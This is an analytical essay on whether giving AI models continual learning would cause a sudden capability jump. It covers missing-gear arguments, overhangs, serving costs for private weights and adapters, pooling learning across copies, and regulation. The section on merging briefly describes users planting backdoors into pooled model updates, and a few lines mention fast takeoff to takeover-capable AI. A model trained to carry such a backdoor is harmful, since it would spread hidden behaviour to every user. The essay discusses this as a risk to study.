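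Researchers have tried versions of the test with a frozen model, and disagree about the results. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one reader cited a system that had trained on records of another agent's learning and then improved faster than that agent. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then beating the opponent yourself in two. He saw this as learning how to beat that opponent, not learning how to learn. The reader conceded that the published graph didn't show the system outperforming the best play in its training data. Another reader reported a small success with a recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step. The network learned from 50-round records to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines, and then kept learning correctly up to round 100, which is still far short of a million moves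 of Breakout.

Labs' spending is also evidence, though less direct. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that labs are paying to train particular job skills into their models in advance, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn on the job. He also quotes Byrnes's remark that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, without anyone redesigning it for them. Heavy spending on ready-made skills suggests that labs don't expect a full solution to on-the-job learning soon. It is only weak evidence about whether that solution will require training from scratch, because a lab that expected to need a new kind of system in ten years would spend the same way.

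The claim that the ingredient can't be added to existing models is also easier to refute than to support. One existing model that learned a new profession on the job would refute it, even if the model learned slowly and at great expense. A failed attempt would rule out only the method tried. To show that developers need to start from scratch, someone would have to build a new system that keeps learning, then try seriously to give an existing model the same ability and fail.

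## Whether adding the last missing part produces a jump

Suppose someone does manage to give an existing model the ability to keep learning. Many people expect the effect to be sudden, because everything else is already in place. The argument has four premises:

1. Existing models are strong in almost everything except one ingredient, X.
2. X multiplies the value of the abilities they already have.
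3. Developers can add X cheaply.
4. X arrives in working form all at once.

If all four conditions hold, capability jumps when X arrives. A model that lacks several things will still be held back by the others after it gains one. If X contributes only a little, it won't transform the rest, and if it is expensive, it will spread slowly. If X improves gradually, so will everything that depends on it.

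### Gears, sauces and thresholds

The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* describes the idea behind this argument. A missing gear is a small final piece that causes a jump, just as adding one missing wheel can make a stopped clock run. A secret sauce is a major conceptual breakthrough, the discovery of a deep principle of intelligence. People use the terms inconsistently, and a companion page, *Secret sauce for intelligence*, counts an essential last gear as a kind of secret sauce. Still, the distinction helps separate two views of what will happen to language models. Byrnes expects them to be replaced by his simple core of the cortex, which would be a secret sauce, while those who hope to add continual learning to existing models are treating it as a missing gear.

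The idea of a payoff threshold is more general, because it assumes only that usefulness changes abruptly at some level of ability, and nothing about the final piece. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve steadily for centuries, although any particular boat either reaches the next island or doesn't.

The evidence for missing gears comes mostly from brains. The wiki page quotes Wei Dai's argument that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been built very much like a typical professor's, so a few small design changes may separate a good mind from an extraordinary one. Humans and chimpanzees are also close relatives with very different achievements. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused. AI developers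 do select for usefulness, and would probably make such changes as they went along.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, answers in a debate with Christiano that small changes with very wide effects must exist (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Whatever evolution was selecting for, he says, it turned an ape into a general thinker without adding very many genes. His argument seems right, but it leaves open whether AI researchers will find such a change in one step or approach it through a series of weaker versions.

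### What multiplication can and can't do

The claim that X multiplies everything else is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a job requires five abilities, and the chance of doing it well is the product of the five:

$$P = a_1 \times a_2 \times a_3 \times a_4 \times x$$

If the first four are 0.9 each and $x$, the ability to learn on the job, is 0.1, the model succeeds 6.6% of the time. Raising $x$ to 0.9 without changing the other four makes the success rate nine times as high, or 59%.

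If $x$ makes that move overnight, success at the job jumps. If $x$ rises by 0.1 a year, success rises by about 6.6 percentage points a year for eight years and reaches the same level. Multiplication makes the missing ability very important, but success rises suddenly only if that ability does.

It can make a steady improvement look sudden, though. Many jobs need the same ability repeatedly. The last column of the table assumes that the job goes well only if the model learns successfully on five separate occasions, so $x$ appears in the product five times.

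| Level of X | Success if the job needs X once | Success if the job needs X five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 19.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 45.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 38.7% |

In the last column, more than two thirds of the gain comes between 0.7 and 0.9. An employer who tried the model once a year would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a steep rise, which a researcher could anticipate by measuring $x$ directly.

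The same arithmetic explains what people mean by an overhang, which is unused potential that one further advance would release. Suppose developers spend years raising the other four abilities from 0.5 to 0.9. This raises success from 0.6% to 6.6% if $x$ is 0.1, but from 5.6% to 59% if $x$ is 0.9. Most of the benefit of their work therefore doesn't appear until $x$ improves, and the more the other abilities improve while $x$ stays low, the larger the gain when $x$ rises.

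But abilities may not multiply like this. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 LessWrong essay, describes a hypothetical AI that is good at perception, language, cumulative learning and finding new kinds of action, but poor at managing its own mental activity. The essay suggests that Christiano would expect this AI to be fairly capable, while researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would expect it to be much less so. In the five-ability example, this is roughly the difference between averaging the scores and multiplying them. If four scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the average is 0.74, so raising the weak score to 0.9 improves the result by only about a fifth.

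Whether adding continual learning produces a jump seems to depend on the job. The best current models lack lasting learning, but they already match professionals on about four in ten of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. They couldn't do that if overall ability were strictly the product of its parts, with one part near zero. Yet Patel can't use them as video editors. Continual learning would probably make a large difference in jobs that depend on accumulated experience, and a small one in jobs that a newcomer could do with a good brief.

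### Whether only one thing is missing

Lists of missing abilities usually have more than one item. The 2020 essay reproduces Stuart Russell's list of four: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new action sets and managing one's own mental activity. It also gives a list from AI Impacts that includes causal models, common sense and the transfer of lessons between tasks. Language models have since made great progress on several of these, which supports the idea that few gaps remain. But some gaps may be hard to see until developers close the more obvious ones.

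If two of the five abilities are at 0.1 and three are at 0.9, the model succeeds 0.7% of the time. Fixing one of the two raises this to 6.6%, again a ninefold improvement, but the model still fails at 14 jobs out of 15. Fixing the other raises it to 59%, and observers will probably give that last fix all the credit. So an ability could be as valuable as its supporters say and still disappoint when it is added, because another is also missing.

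Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, didn't expect continual learning by itself to bring general AI between 2026 and 2028. Around the end of 2025, he argued that pretraining gives models general but shallow intelligence, while reinforcement learning gives them deep skill in narrow areas that developers pick by hand. He thought continual learning might only adapt a model to its workplace at the shallow level, which could still be worth a lot of money and displace enough workers to alarm politicians. To become generally capable, a model would also need to choose new skills for itself and train on them with reinforcement learning.

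One reader objected that learning on the job should let models finish much longer tasks, which would matter a great deal even if the learning were shallow. Nesov replied that pretraining alone wouldn't make models adapt well enough to get around their other weaknesses. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his view that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman skill where a computer can check the answers. They don't show what a model would do with a year's experience of work that a computer can't check, which is what he and the reader disagree about.

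### What learning on the job would be worth

In June 2025 Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more training data. He thought automating most of the rest would require continual learning, so he forecast a jump in the models' value once it worked.

A small gain in an AI's capability can have a large practical effect if it makes checking the AI's work no longer worth the cost. Suppose a task costs \$100 when a person does it, a person can check the result for \$30, and an undetected mistake costs the employer \$1,000. The AI itself costs almost nothing. If it gets 90% of tasks right, the employer pays for checking all of them and redoing one in ten, or \$40 per task. At 96%, the cost is \$34. Just above 96.7%, it becomes cheaper to stop checking and accept the occasional mistake. Spending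 on human work then falls from about \$33 per task to nothing, after an improvement of a fraction of a percentage point.

The employer's total cost barely changes at that moment, because the expected mistakes cost about as much as the checking did. So employment jumps without a similar jump in value. An AI that remembered its corrections might reach this point sooner, but at different times for different tasks, because the costs of checking and mistakes vary. The economy as a whole would therefore change more smoothly than any one job.

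AI Impacts gives a broader reason to doubt sudden changes in value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Buyers would pay up to a hundred times more for such a gun, so manufacturers would build it as soon as they could do so for slightly less than that. The first fast guns would be far better but also far more expensive, so buyers would gain little at first. Similarly, if continual learning is worth as much as Patel thinks, labs should be willing to sell a slow and costly form of it long before they have a cheap one.

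This argument works best when everybody knows where the threshold is. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether AI Impacts assumes this. A gun maker who needs faster bullets can pay for more powder and a stronger barrel. A lab that wants continual learning can spend more on research, but it may not know what to build, in which case no amount of money buys an early version. The labs are somewhere in between, since they have several methods that partly work but can't tell which will improve.

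### Spare memory and spare compute

The LessWrong essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the most direct argument for an overhang. A model's weights and its context window each hold far more than a person could remember, but nothing passes from the context window into the weights. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Since both kinds of memory already exist, a method that connected them might produce a "step change in general capability".

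The essay is fairly cautious about whether such a method is available. Its main evidence comes from experiments with Titans and HOPE, which used small models, and it notes that keeping separate weights for each user would make models much less efficient to run. It says the winning method may look quite different from either. The amnesia comparison also makes the repair sound simpler than it is, because a patient with amnesia has lost a system that once worked, whereas nobody has designed a language model's weights to take in a day's experience without damage.

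A reader of the essay suggested that the bottleneck is data. Models train on books, documents and snippets of text joined together, and almost none of this shows someone failing, getting feedback and improving over a long period. Titans might already be able to learn that way, crudely, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on suitable examples. The reader thought large companies could probably afford to collect them. If this is right, adding the capability to an existing model would need little compute but a lot of expensive data, and the ability would most likely grow with the amount of data.

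Spare compute could be a much bigger overhang. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs of $10^{27}$ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as a person does, with the same amount of computation, existing data centres would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once.

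Greenblatt takes this as a reason to expect that the first systems will either learn less from each experience than people do or need far more computation to learn as much. A method that needed 1,000 times the brain's computation would reduce those 3,000 lifetimes to about three. The data centres would still be useful, but most of the surplus would be gone, and it would return only as researchers made the method more efficient. He thinks labs will probably automate AI research before any system matches the best people at learning on the job.

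The same data centres can support the opposite forecast. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that labs won't risk a new approach while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects labs to spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and one of those ideas to let progress continue from roughly the same point at roughly the same rate. The spare compute would then prevent a delay rather than cause a jump. This assumes that the new approach first becomes usable at about the level where language models have stalled. If it worked far better than the stalled models, the spare compute would make the jump larger.

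### Poor versions first

The weakest of the four premises is that X arrives all at once. Even Patel rejects it, writing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that solving continual learning won't be "a singular one-and-done achievement". Labs have a strong incentive to release even a poor version as soon as it is useful. Patel therefore forecasts gradual technical progress but a discontinuity in value. The two forecasts are consistent if X becomes useful only past some threshold, or if the last stretch of progress is quick.

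*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another LessWrong essay, describes the most gradual path. If nobody solves how to update weights during use, better notes and context handling could replace such updates for most practical purposes. The missing capability would then have no specific arrival date.

Kokotajlo described a path of ever more frequent fine-tuning on real work, which also leads through poor versions but is much faster. His AI 2027 scenario moves from a clumsy method to an elegant one within about half a year. He expected AI to be doing much of the research by then, so advances that would otherwise have taken until 2032 would come within the same year. Each step is small, but customers would still see large changes from one winter to the next.

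Christiano argues that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to do it well, so somebody usually does the worse version first. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

Guns fit this pattern. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, early firearms were worse than crossbows, later ones were better in some ways and worse in others, and muskets and rifles followed over several centuries. Many separate inventions went into guns, and a gun that lacked the latest one still fired. The essay gives two kinds of exception. Powered flight came quickly, in part because very few people had been working on it, so the Wright brothers could make several advances in a row. Nuclear weapons came suddenly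 because a chain reaction doesn't start until every condition is in place.

Yudkowsky thinks the pattern is less reassuring than it sounds, because one can always find a precursor by looking for it. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers' earlier machines weren't just aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. His best example from AI is AlphaGo, which combined mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go.

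Continual learning has attracted far too much effort to be a case like early flight. It could still resemble a chain reaction, if learning during use were worthless below some level of quality and rapidly became valuable above it, but in experiments so far, partial solutions have given partial benefits. The sparse updates that Jessy Lin and colleagues tested reduced forgetting without ending it, and each level of memory that Behrouz and colleagues added to a Llama model helped it retain the first of two new languages.

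A simple model suggests how this might continue. Suppose a system learns one unit of skill a week and loses a fixed share of everything it has learned. Its skill levels off when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, which happens at 2 units if it loses half each week, 10 if it loses 10%, and 100 if it loses 1%. In this model, equal reductions in the rate of forgetting raise the final skill level by larger and larger amounts, but there is no point at which learning suddenly starts.

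The model also implies that a system able to learn still needs time to build skills. At a loss of 1% a week, it takes about 69 weeks to get halfway to its ceiling. Even if a lab solved forgetting in one afternoon, its models would start with the skills they already had. Consistent with this, Patel's August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast compares leaving a provider whose model has learned a company's ways to firing an employee with months of context. A provider could shorten the wait by training on stored records of past work or by pooling what many copies learn.

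Byrnes agrees that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he expects nobody to notice, because the bad versions will do nothing that language models can't already do better. He thinks that by the time such a system looks impressive, it might be no more than 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. One commenter on his essay added that the order of assembly matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that all ran, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might get nothing to move until the last piece was in. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise see nothing work until they add the last part.

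The case for a jump is stronger for a system trained from scratch than for a language model that gains the missing part. A from-scratch system has to catch up with existing models in everything else before anyone wants it, so its early progress can stay hidden. An addition to an existing model starts from that model's full ability, so even a slight improvement is useful and easy to see. If poor versions of continual learning are possible, they are more likely to appear in public as additions to existing models.

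### When a learning method would release an overhang

In a LessWrong discussion about fast takeoff, one commenter proposed a scenario in which somebody gets autonomous learning to work reliably in language models. Autonomous learning here means continuing to improve without new data from people, as mathematicians would if they were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. The precedent was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games and became superhuman within days.

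Another commenter replied that this would cause a fast takeoff only under special conditions:

1. Developers run short of data for ordinary training.
2. For years, nobody finds a way for models to learn without it.
3. Somebody then finds a method that works very well before anyone has found one that works fairly well.
4. Labs can quickly scale up by a factor of about 100 in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
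5. That increase is enough to make AI capable of taking over.

The commenter pointed out that the list would work just as well for any other algorithm, such as a successor to the transformer. The jump comes from a large algorithmic improvement that arrives without smaller ones before it, and nothing about learning makes that more likely than usual. Until data runs out, labs also have less reason to use a learning method less efficient than ordinary training.

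In mathematics and programming, the condition that a method arrive with no weaker predecessor has already failed. Models there learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, and these methods have improved over several generations. A third participant explained that those subjects came first because a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it. It can then make many attempts, keep the best and train on them. A proof or a program is often easier to check than to write, but it is harder to tell whether a podcast clip will interest an audience. Autonomous learning will therefore probably spread from one kind of work to another as models get better at evaluating that work, more gradually than the phrase "getting it to work" suggests.

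Progress in Go programs also looks less sudden on closer inspection. Greenblatt reads the published results as showing that AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But the original AlphaGo already played as well as the best people. A single system can pass through the whole human range in a day while the best system in the world improves by much less. A new learning system would surprise people in the same way only if nothing comparable already existed.

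### How likely a jump is

AI Impacts starts from the observation that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, then asks whether AI is a special case. It finds none of the arguments for this convincing, though it considers the question open. One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple discovery. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, and few of them caused jumps. The low base rate is a good starting point, but it is weak evidence about a case as unusual as a machine that can learn any job.

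In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt estimated the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress, which he equated with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He put the chance at about 10% before AI could fully automate AI research, and about 20% at some point before AI was far beyond human ability. The 20% includes the 10%, so about half of the chance lies in the period when AI is doing the research. He gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

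These are one person's rough estimates. They cover any kind of breakthrough, so the chance that continual learning in particular causes such a jump should be lower. Greenblatt also thought people in AI safety tended to underrate the possibility, and that more compute, more researchers and more automation of research would make it more likely. All three have increased since he wrote. A two-year jump is much smaller than the jumps AI Impacts counts, so a 20% chance of one is compatible with AI Impacts' very low base rate.

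## How an improvement reaches the copies already in use

Even a large improvement in the best model changes little until it reaches the copies people use. Predictions that this will happen at once often confuse three processes. A provider can send one update to every copy, as providers already do routinely. Each copy can also learn separately from its own work, which makes the model more expensive to run. Finally, the provider can combine what all the copies have learned in a single model, but this raises problems that nobody has fully solved.

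### One update for every copy

A provider's data centres hold a number of identical sets of a model's weights, and each set produces text for thousands of users at the same time. To upgrade the model, the provider loads a new file of weights and sends new requests to the new version. If the architecture has changed, as with DeepSeek's sparse attention, the provider also needs new software. This process is the same whether developers produced the file by adding something to an old model or by training a new one from random weights, and customers don't have to do anything. The main exception is a model that people have downloaded, because its developer can't replace their copies.

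Many people expect any breakthrough to reach every copy at once. AI Impacts discusses two versions of the argument. In the deployment-scaling version, building one advanced system takes enormous effort but making many more takes very little, so the total amount of machine intelligence could jump. In the train-versus-test version, searching for a good design takes more computation than training one system, and training takes more than running it, so anyone with enough hardware to find and train an advanced AI could run vast numbers of copies.

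DeepSeek pretrained V4 on 33 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the same computation could generate roughly 100 trillion tokens. A copy that continuously writes 50 tokens a second produces about 400 million in three months. If the training took three months, the same hardware could then run about 250,000 copies at once. The number would be somewhat lower in practice, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

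AI Impacts argues that copying can amplify a jump in capability but probably can't create one, because the same hardware could already have been running a similar number of copies of the previous model. If each copy of the new model does 5% more useful work, the total rises by 5%, whether there are ten copies or a million. AI Impacts accepts that human-level software would spread quickly to a lot of hardware if it appeared now, because it would be so much better than whatever the hardware was already doing. That difference will shrink as the language models already in data centres improve.

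The reply is convincing about capability, but copying can still make the effects more abrupt. When a model becomes good enough at a given task to go unchecked, all its copies reach that level on the same day, whereas human workers reach it one at a time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds that people differ hugely in how much they contribute to knowledge work, with the best contributing a disproportionate share. A company can't copy its best researcher, but once a model matches that researcher, all its copies do, so a modest improvement near the top of the human range could have what Patel calls an explosive impact.

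### What a private set of weights costs

Continual learning would make the copies differ. If an assistant's weights change when an editor corrects it, at least some of its weights must be used for her alone, and the cost depends on how many.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained the economics on a blackboard in an interview with Patel. To add one token to each conversation in a batch, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply by them. Fetching the weights takes about as long for a thousand conversations as for a hundred, while the multiplication takes longer with every conversation. The provider uses its chips well when the multiplication takes at least as long as the fetching:

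$$B \times \frac{N_{\text{active}}}{C} \;\ge\; \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{M}$$

Here $B$ is the number of conversations in the batch, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of weights in the model, and $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number it uses for each token. $C$ is the number of multiplications the chips can do per second, and $M$ is the number of weights they can fetch per second. On most GPUs, $C/M$ is around 300, so the batch needs at least $300 \times N_{\text{total}}/N_{\text{active}}$ conversations.

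Pope treats DeepSeek V3 as using 32 of its 256 experts for each token, or one in eight, so the batch should hold at least $300 \times 8 = 2{,}400$ conversations. Patel uses the same figure. Pope also says V3 uses 37 billion of its 700 billion weights for each token, which would put the minimum closer to 5,700. A popular model fills such batches easily. A new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds, so a request waits at most that long.

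A person with a private set of weights has a batch of one. The chips fetch only the active weights, but they do one multiplication with each in the time they could have done 300, so each token takes about 300 times as much chip time as in a full batch. Patel puts the penalty at 100 times or more, and Pope says serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much. The penalty shrinks quickly as use grows. If the efficient batch size is 2,400 conversations, a company that keeps 240 going at once would pay about ten times the normal cost per token. All these ratios are somewhat too high for long conversations, because the chips must also fetch each conversation's own record of earlier tokens, and batching doesn't reduce that work.

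Memory is a further expense. At half a byte each, 700 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which the provider must either keep loaded while the customer is away or reload when she returns. Patel concludes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that private weights would strongly favour big organizations. A bank whose staff and agents keep thousands of conversations going could have its own continually updated model at close to the normal price, while a freelance editor could not.

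### Adapters and notes

That conclusion holds only if learning on the job requires changes to most of the weights. If a small adapter is enough, customers can still share a batch. A layer with a LoRA adapter turns its input $x$ into $Wx + BAx$, where $W$ holds the shared weights and $BA$ is one customer's adapter. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how serving systems compute $Wx$ for all the customers' requests together, then compute each customer's $BAx$ separately and add it. If the adapter has 1% as many weights as the model, nearly all the computation is still shared.

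Adapters also reduce storage. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that a provider with separately fine-tuned models must store a full model for each use, but with adapters it stores one full model plus the adapters. Assuming again that each adapter is 1% of the model's size, a provider with 1,000 customers and a 350-gigabyte model would need just under 4 terabytes instead of 350.

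Businesses already deploy thousands of specialized models as adapters on a shared base, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey. *Scute* (2026) uses types of adapter that take only a few megabytes per customer, and serves 1,024 customers from a single RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. An ordinary LoRA adapter that matches the accuracy of one of these types takes 0.34 gigabytes, so 1,024 of them would need about 350 gigabytes. With the small adapters, the card could handle 1.5 times as many requests per second before responses became too slow. However, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that mixing adapters of different sizes and running short of memory severely degrade performance.

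These systems show that providers can serve private adapters cheaply, but they don't show that an adapter can hold a year's experience. The editor's six months of corrections total 2.5 million tokens, or around 10 megabytes of plain text, which is larger than one of *Scute*'s small adapters. An adapter only has to store the editor's taste, not the text itself, but nobody knows how much space that takes.

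| | Full private weights | Small adapter | Text notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per customer | A whole model, perhaps hundreds of gigabytes | A few megabytes to a few gigabytes | Usually well under a few megabytes |
| Sharing a batch with other customers | Not possible | Possible for nearly all the computation | Possible, but the model must read the notes again in each session |
| What it can hold | Anything that training can teach the model | A limited range of changes | Whatever someone can put into words |
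| When the provider releases a new model | The provider must repeat the customer's training | The provider must train a new adapter | The notes still work |

The last row matters most for the speed of a rollout. An adapter adjusts particular weights, so it is of little use once very different weights replace them. Suppose a provider releases a much better model after the editor's assistant has spent a year learning her taste. She can keep the old assistant or switch to a more capable one that hasn't learned her taste. To give her both the new capability and the learned taste, the provider must have saved her corrections and must train the new model on them. Notes avoid this problem because any later model can read them. Continual learning in the weights would therefore make it harder to upgrade every copy at once, whichever way developers built the new model.

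### One model that learns every job

If the provider could combine what the copies learn, their differences would become an advantage. Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model work throughout the economy and each learns its own job as a person would. Unlike people, the copies could merge their knowledge, so a single model would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought this model might rapidly become a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms.

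Having many copies can make up for slow learning. One reader of Patel's December 2025 essay suggested that a collective of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to master something, yet still master it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering the data. With 10,000 copies and perfect pooling, the collective would gather its data in a tenth of the time the person needs. A crude learning method added to an existing model might therefore be enough to produce a jump, provided that very many copies use it.

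Pooling what many copies learn works only where they can do the same kind of work at the same time. It wouldn't work for war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It also wouldn't work for learning one editor's taste. Thousands of copies working for other editors could teach the model a great deal about editing, but only she can provide information about what she likes.

Learning also uses computing power. Greenblatt gave this as a reason a superintelligence might not arrive so quickly, in a reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Even in the simplest case, a fleet that trained once on every token it generated would need about four times as much computation as one that only generated them. A provider short of chips would have to choose between serving more customers and learning more from its existing ones.

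### Diminishing returns

Patel expects the benefit of each additional copy to shrink. In his December 2025 essay, he writes that the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

How quickly the benefits fall depends on how much of a job consists of rare events. If a situation comes up in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent cases include it at least once is

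$$1-(1-p)^n$$

After 1,000 cases, there is a 63% chance of having met a situation that comes up once in 1,000 cases, and after 5,000 the chance is more than 99%. If the situation comes up once in a million cases, the chance after 1,000 is only 0.1%. A modest number of copies will therefore see nearly all of a job within days if it consists mostly of common situations. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that many jobs aren't like that. In AI research and physical work, this reader expects even the billionth copy to find important things that all the others have missed.

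Both can be right about different jobs. In either case, pooled learning would probably look fast at first and then slow down. Patel suggests that it may follow a power law in the number of copies. For instance, if every tenfold increase in copies halved the rate of mistakes, going from 1,000 copies to a million would cut that rate to an eighth. That would be valuable, but it would happen in stages as the number of copies grew.

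### Merging, conflict and sabotage

Pooling what the copies have learned by averaging their weights, or by adding up their weight changes, can go wrong even when every copy has learned the right thing. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1, and it should learn to multiply by 4. One copy raises $a$ to 4 and another raises $b$ to 4, so both now give the right answer. Averaging the copies makes each weight 2.5, so the merged network multiplies by 6.25. Adding both changes to the original makes each weight 4, so the network multiplies by 16.

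The error is much smaller when the copies differ only slightly. If the target is 1.1, and one copy raises $a$ to 1.1 while the other raises $b$ to 1.1, the averaged network multiplies by 1.1025. This suggests that providers should merge often, before the copies differ much, but frequent merging leaves less time to check what each copy has learned.

Another approach uses distillation instead of combining weights. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel relays a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialized agents could do their jobs and then bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it by distillation in batches. DeepSeek already distils several specialists into one model, but it trains only a handful of them, on subjects that it chooses. If a million copies had learned in a million workplaces, the provider would have to decide which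 of them are worth imitating, and on what.

The lessons may also conflict. If one publisher wants short sentences and another wants long ones, a model trained on both sets of corrections may satisfy neither. The provider would have to pool only the general editing skills and keep each publisher's preferences in notes or an adapter, but the corrections aren't labelled as general or specific to one publisher.

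Some users will try to teach the model something malicious. Patel asks how a provider that combines learning across users would stop one of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A user who misleads a private copy mainly harms their own work, but combining what the copies learn could spread the damage to every user. Patel knows of little research on keeping a model well behaved while its weights keep changing, since nearly all current methods aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well.

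### Whose experience it is

Pooling also requires permission, because sharing between customers can leak information even when the model learns nothing. *LLMs in Cloud* describes systems that save memory by reusing the model's temporary records of similar text across customers, and warns that attackers can exploit this sharing to recover other people's prompts. Removing a trade secret from a model's weights after training on it is much harder than deleting temporary records.

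Forethought, a research organization, thinks the data could come quickly if people cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people recording their screens and surroundings for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. The bigger uncertainty is whether companies would agree, because a company's competitors could end up using a model trained on its methods. Businesses now favour AI providers that promise never to train on their data.

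Forethought expects money to overcome most of this reluctance, but gives an example in which it might not. Three companies that supply the parts of a sandwich earn \$1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to \$9, or \$3 each if they share it equally. If only two sell, the profit is \$5, and the third company can claim \$4 of it because everyone still needs its data. Each company would therefore rather be the one that holds out, so a deal that would benefit all three may never happen.

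A company could instead let a provider train a model on its data solely for the company's own use. That would keep the company's methods private, but Forethought notes that the model would learn more slowly than one trained on data from many firms. Patel expects labs to push for pooling by subsidizing customers who let a model learn from their sessions, and perhaps by withholding the best models from those who refuse. Pooling will probably be partial, with some industries contributing far more than others.

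### What slows a rollout

Providers don't always release a model when it is ready. According to Patel, Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026. Such a delay makes progress look more sudden to customers, who receive several months of improvement at once. The release may not be a jump by AI Impacts' measure, because the same months have passed and the public model may only be catching up with its earlier trend.

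Continual learning would make delaying a release a greater disadvantage. Patel argues that if models improved mainly through use, a four-month delay would mean four months of lost experience, and a competitor with a weaker model could catch up by releasing it sooner. Labs would then be under pressure to shorten private testing, just as models became harder to test.

Customers also take time to adopt an improvement. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability will have sudden economic effects, because businesses must first develop useful products, train their staff and reorganize, and governments must adapt laws. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy. Patel calls this explanation for AI's limited use so far "cope". He says a truly human-like AI would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read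 all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy could hire more without the usual risk of choosing badly.

Patel's argument is strongest for delays caused by a model's inability to learn. A system that picked up a firm's procedures by itself would need much less product design and staff training, but it would still need legal permission to treat patients or sign off accounts. Adding the ability to a model the firm already uses can also avoid some delay, because the firm can receive it in an ordinary update, while an unfamiliar system trained from scratch may need a new contract and new testing.

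Slow adoption could also hold back capability. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI advanced fastest in coding because text records the work itself, while for most jobs there is only writing about the work. No archive of successful business negotiations compares with the public archives of code. If AI can learn those jobs only by doing them, a model can't become good at every job until employers let it try every job. Forethought is more optimistic. It expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, because by then AI would learn from as little data as people do.

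### Rules for a model that keeps changing

Patel also objects that many proposed regulations assume a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. If a model changed every day, there would be no set point between training and release at which to test it. He suggests that governments wanting safety evaluations should inspect providers every month or quarter instead. A quarterly inspection would still examine about one in 90 of a model's daily versions, and private learning could add a different version for every customer.

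European law partly covers updates to models already in use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and count anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as development of the same model. Providers of the most advanced models must continuously assess and reduce serious risks throughout that life, so updating a model often doesn't by itself exempt a provider from the rules.

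Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for the most advanced models is a third of $10^{25}$ operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

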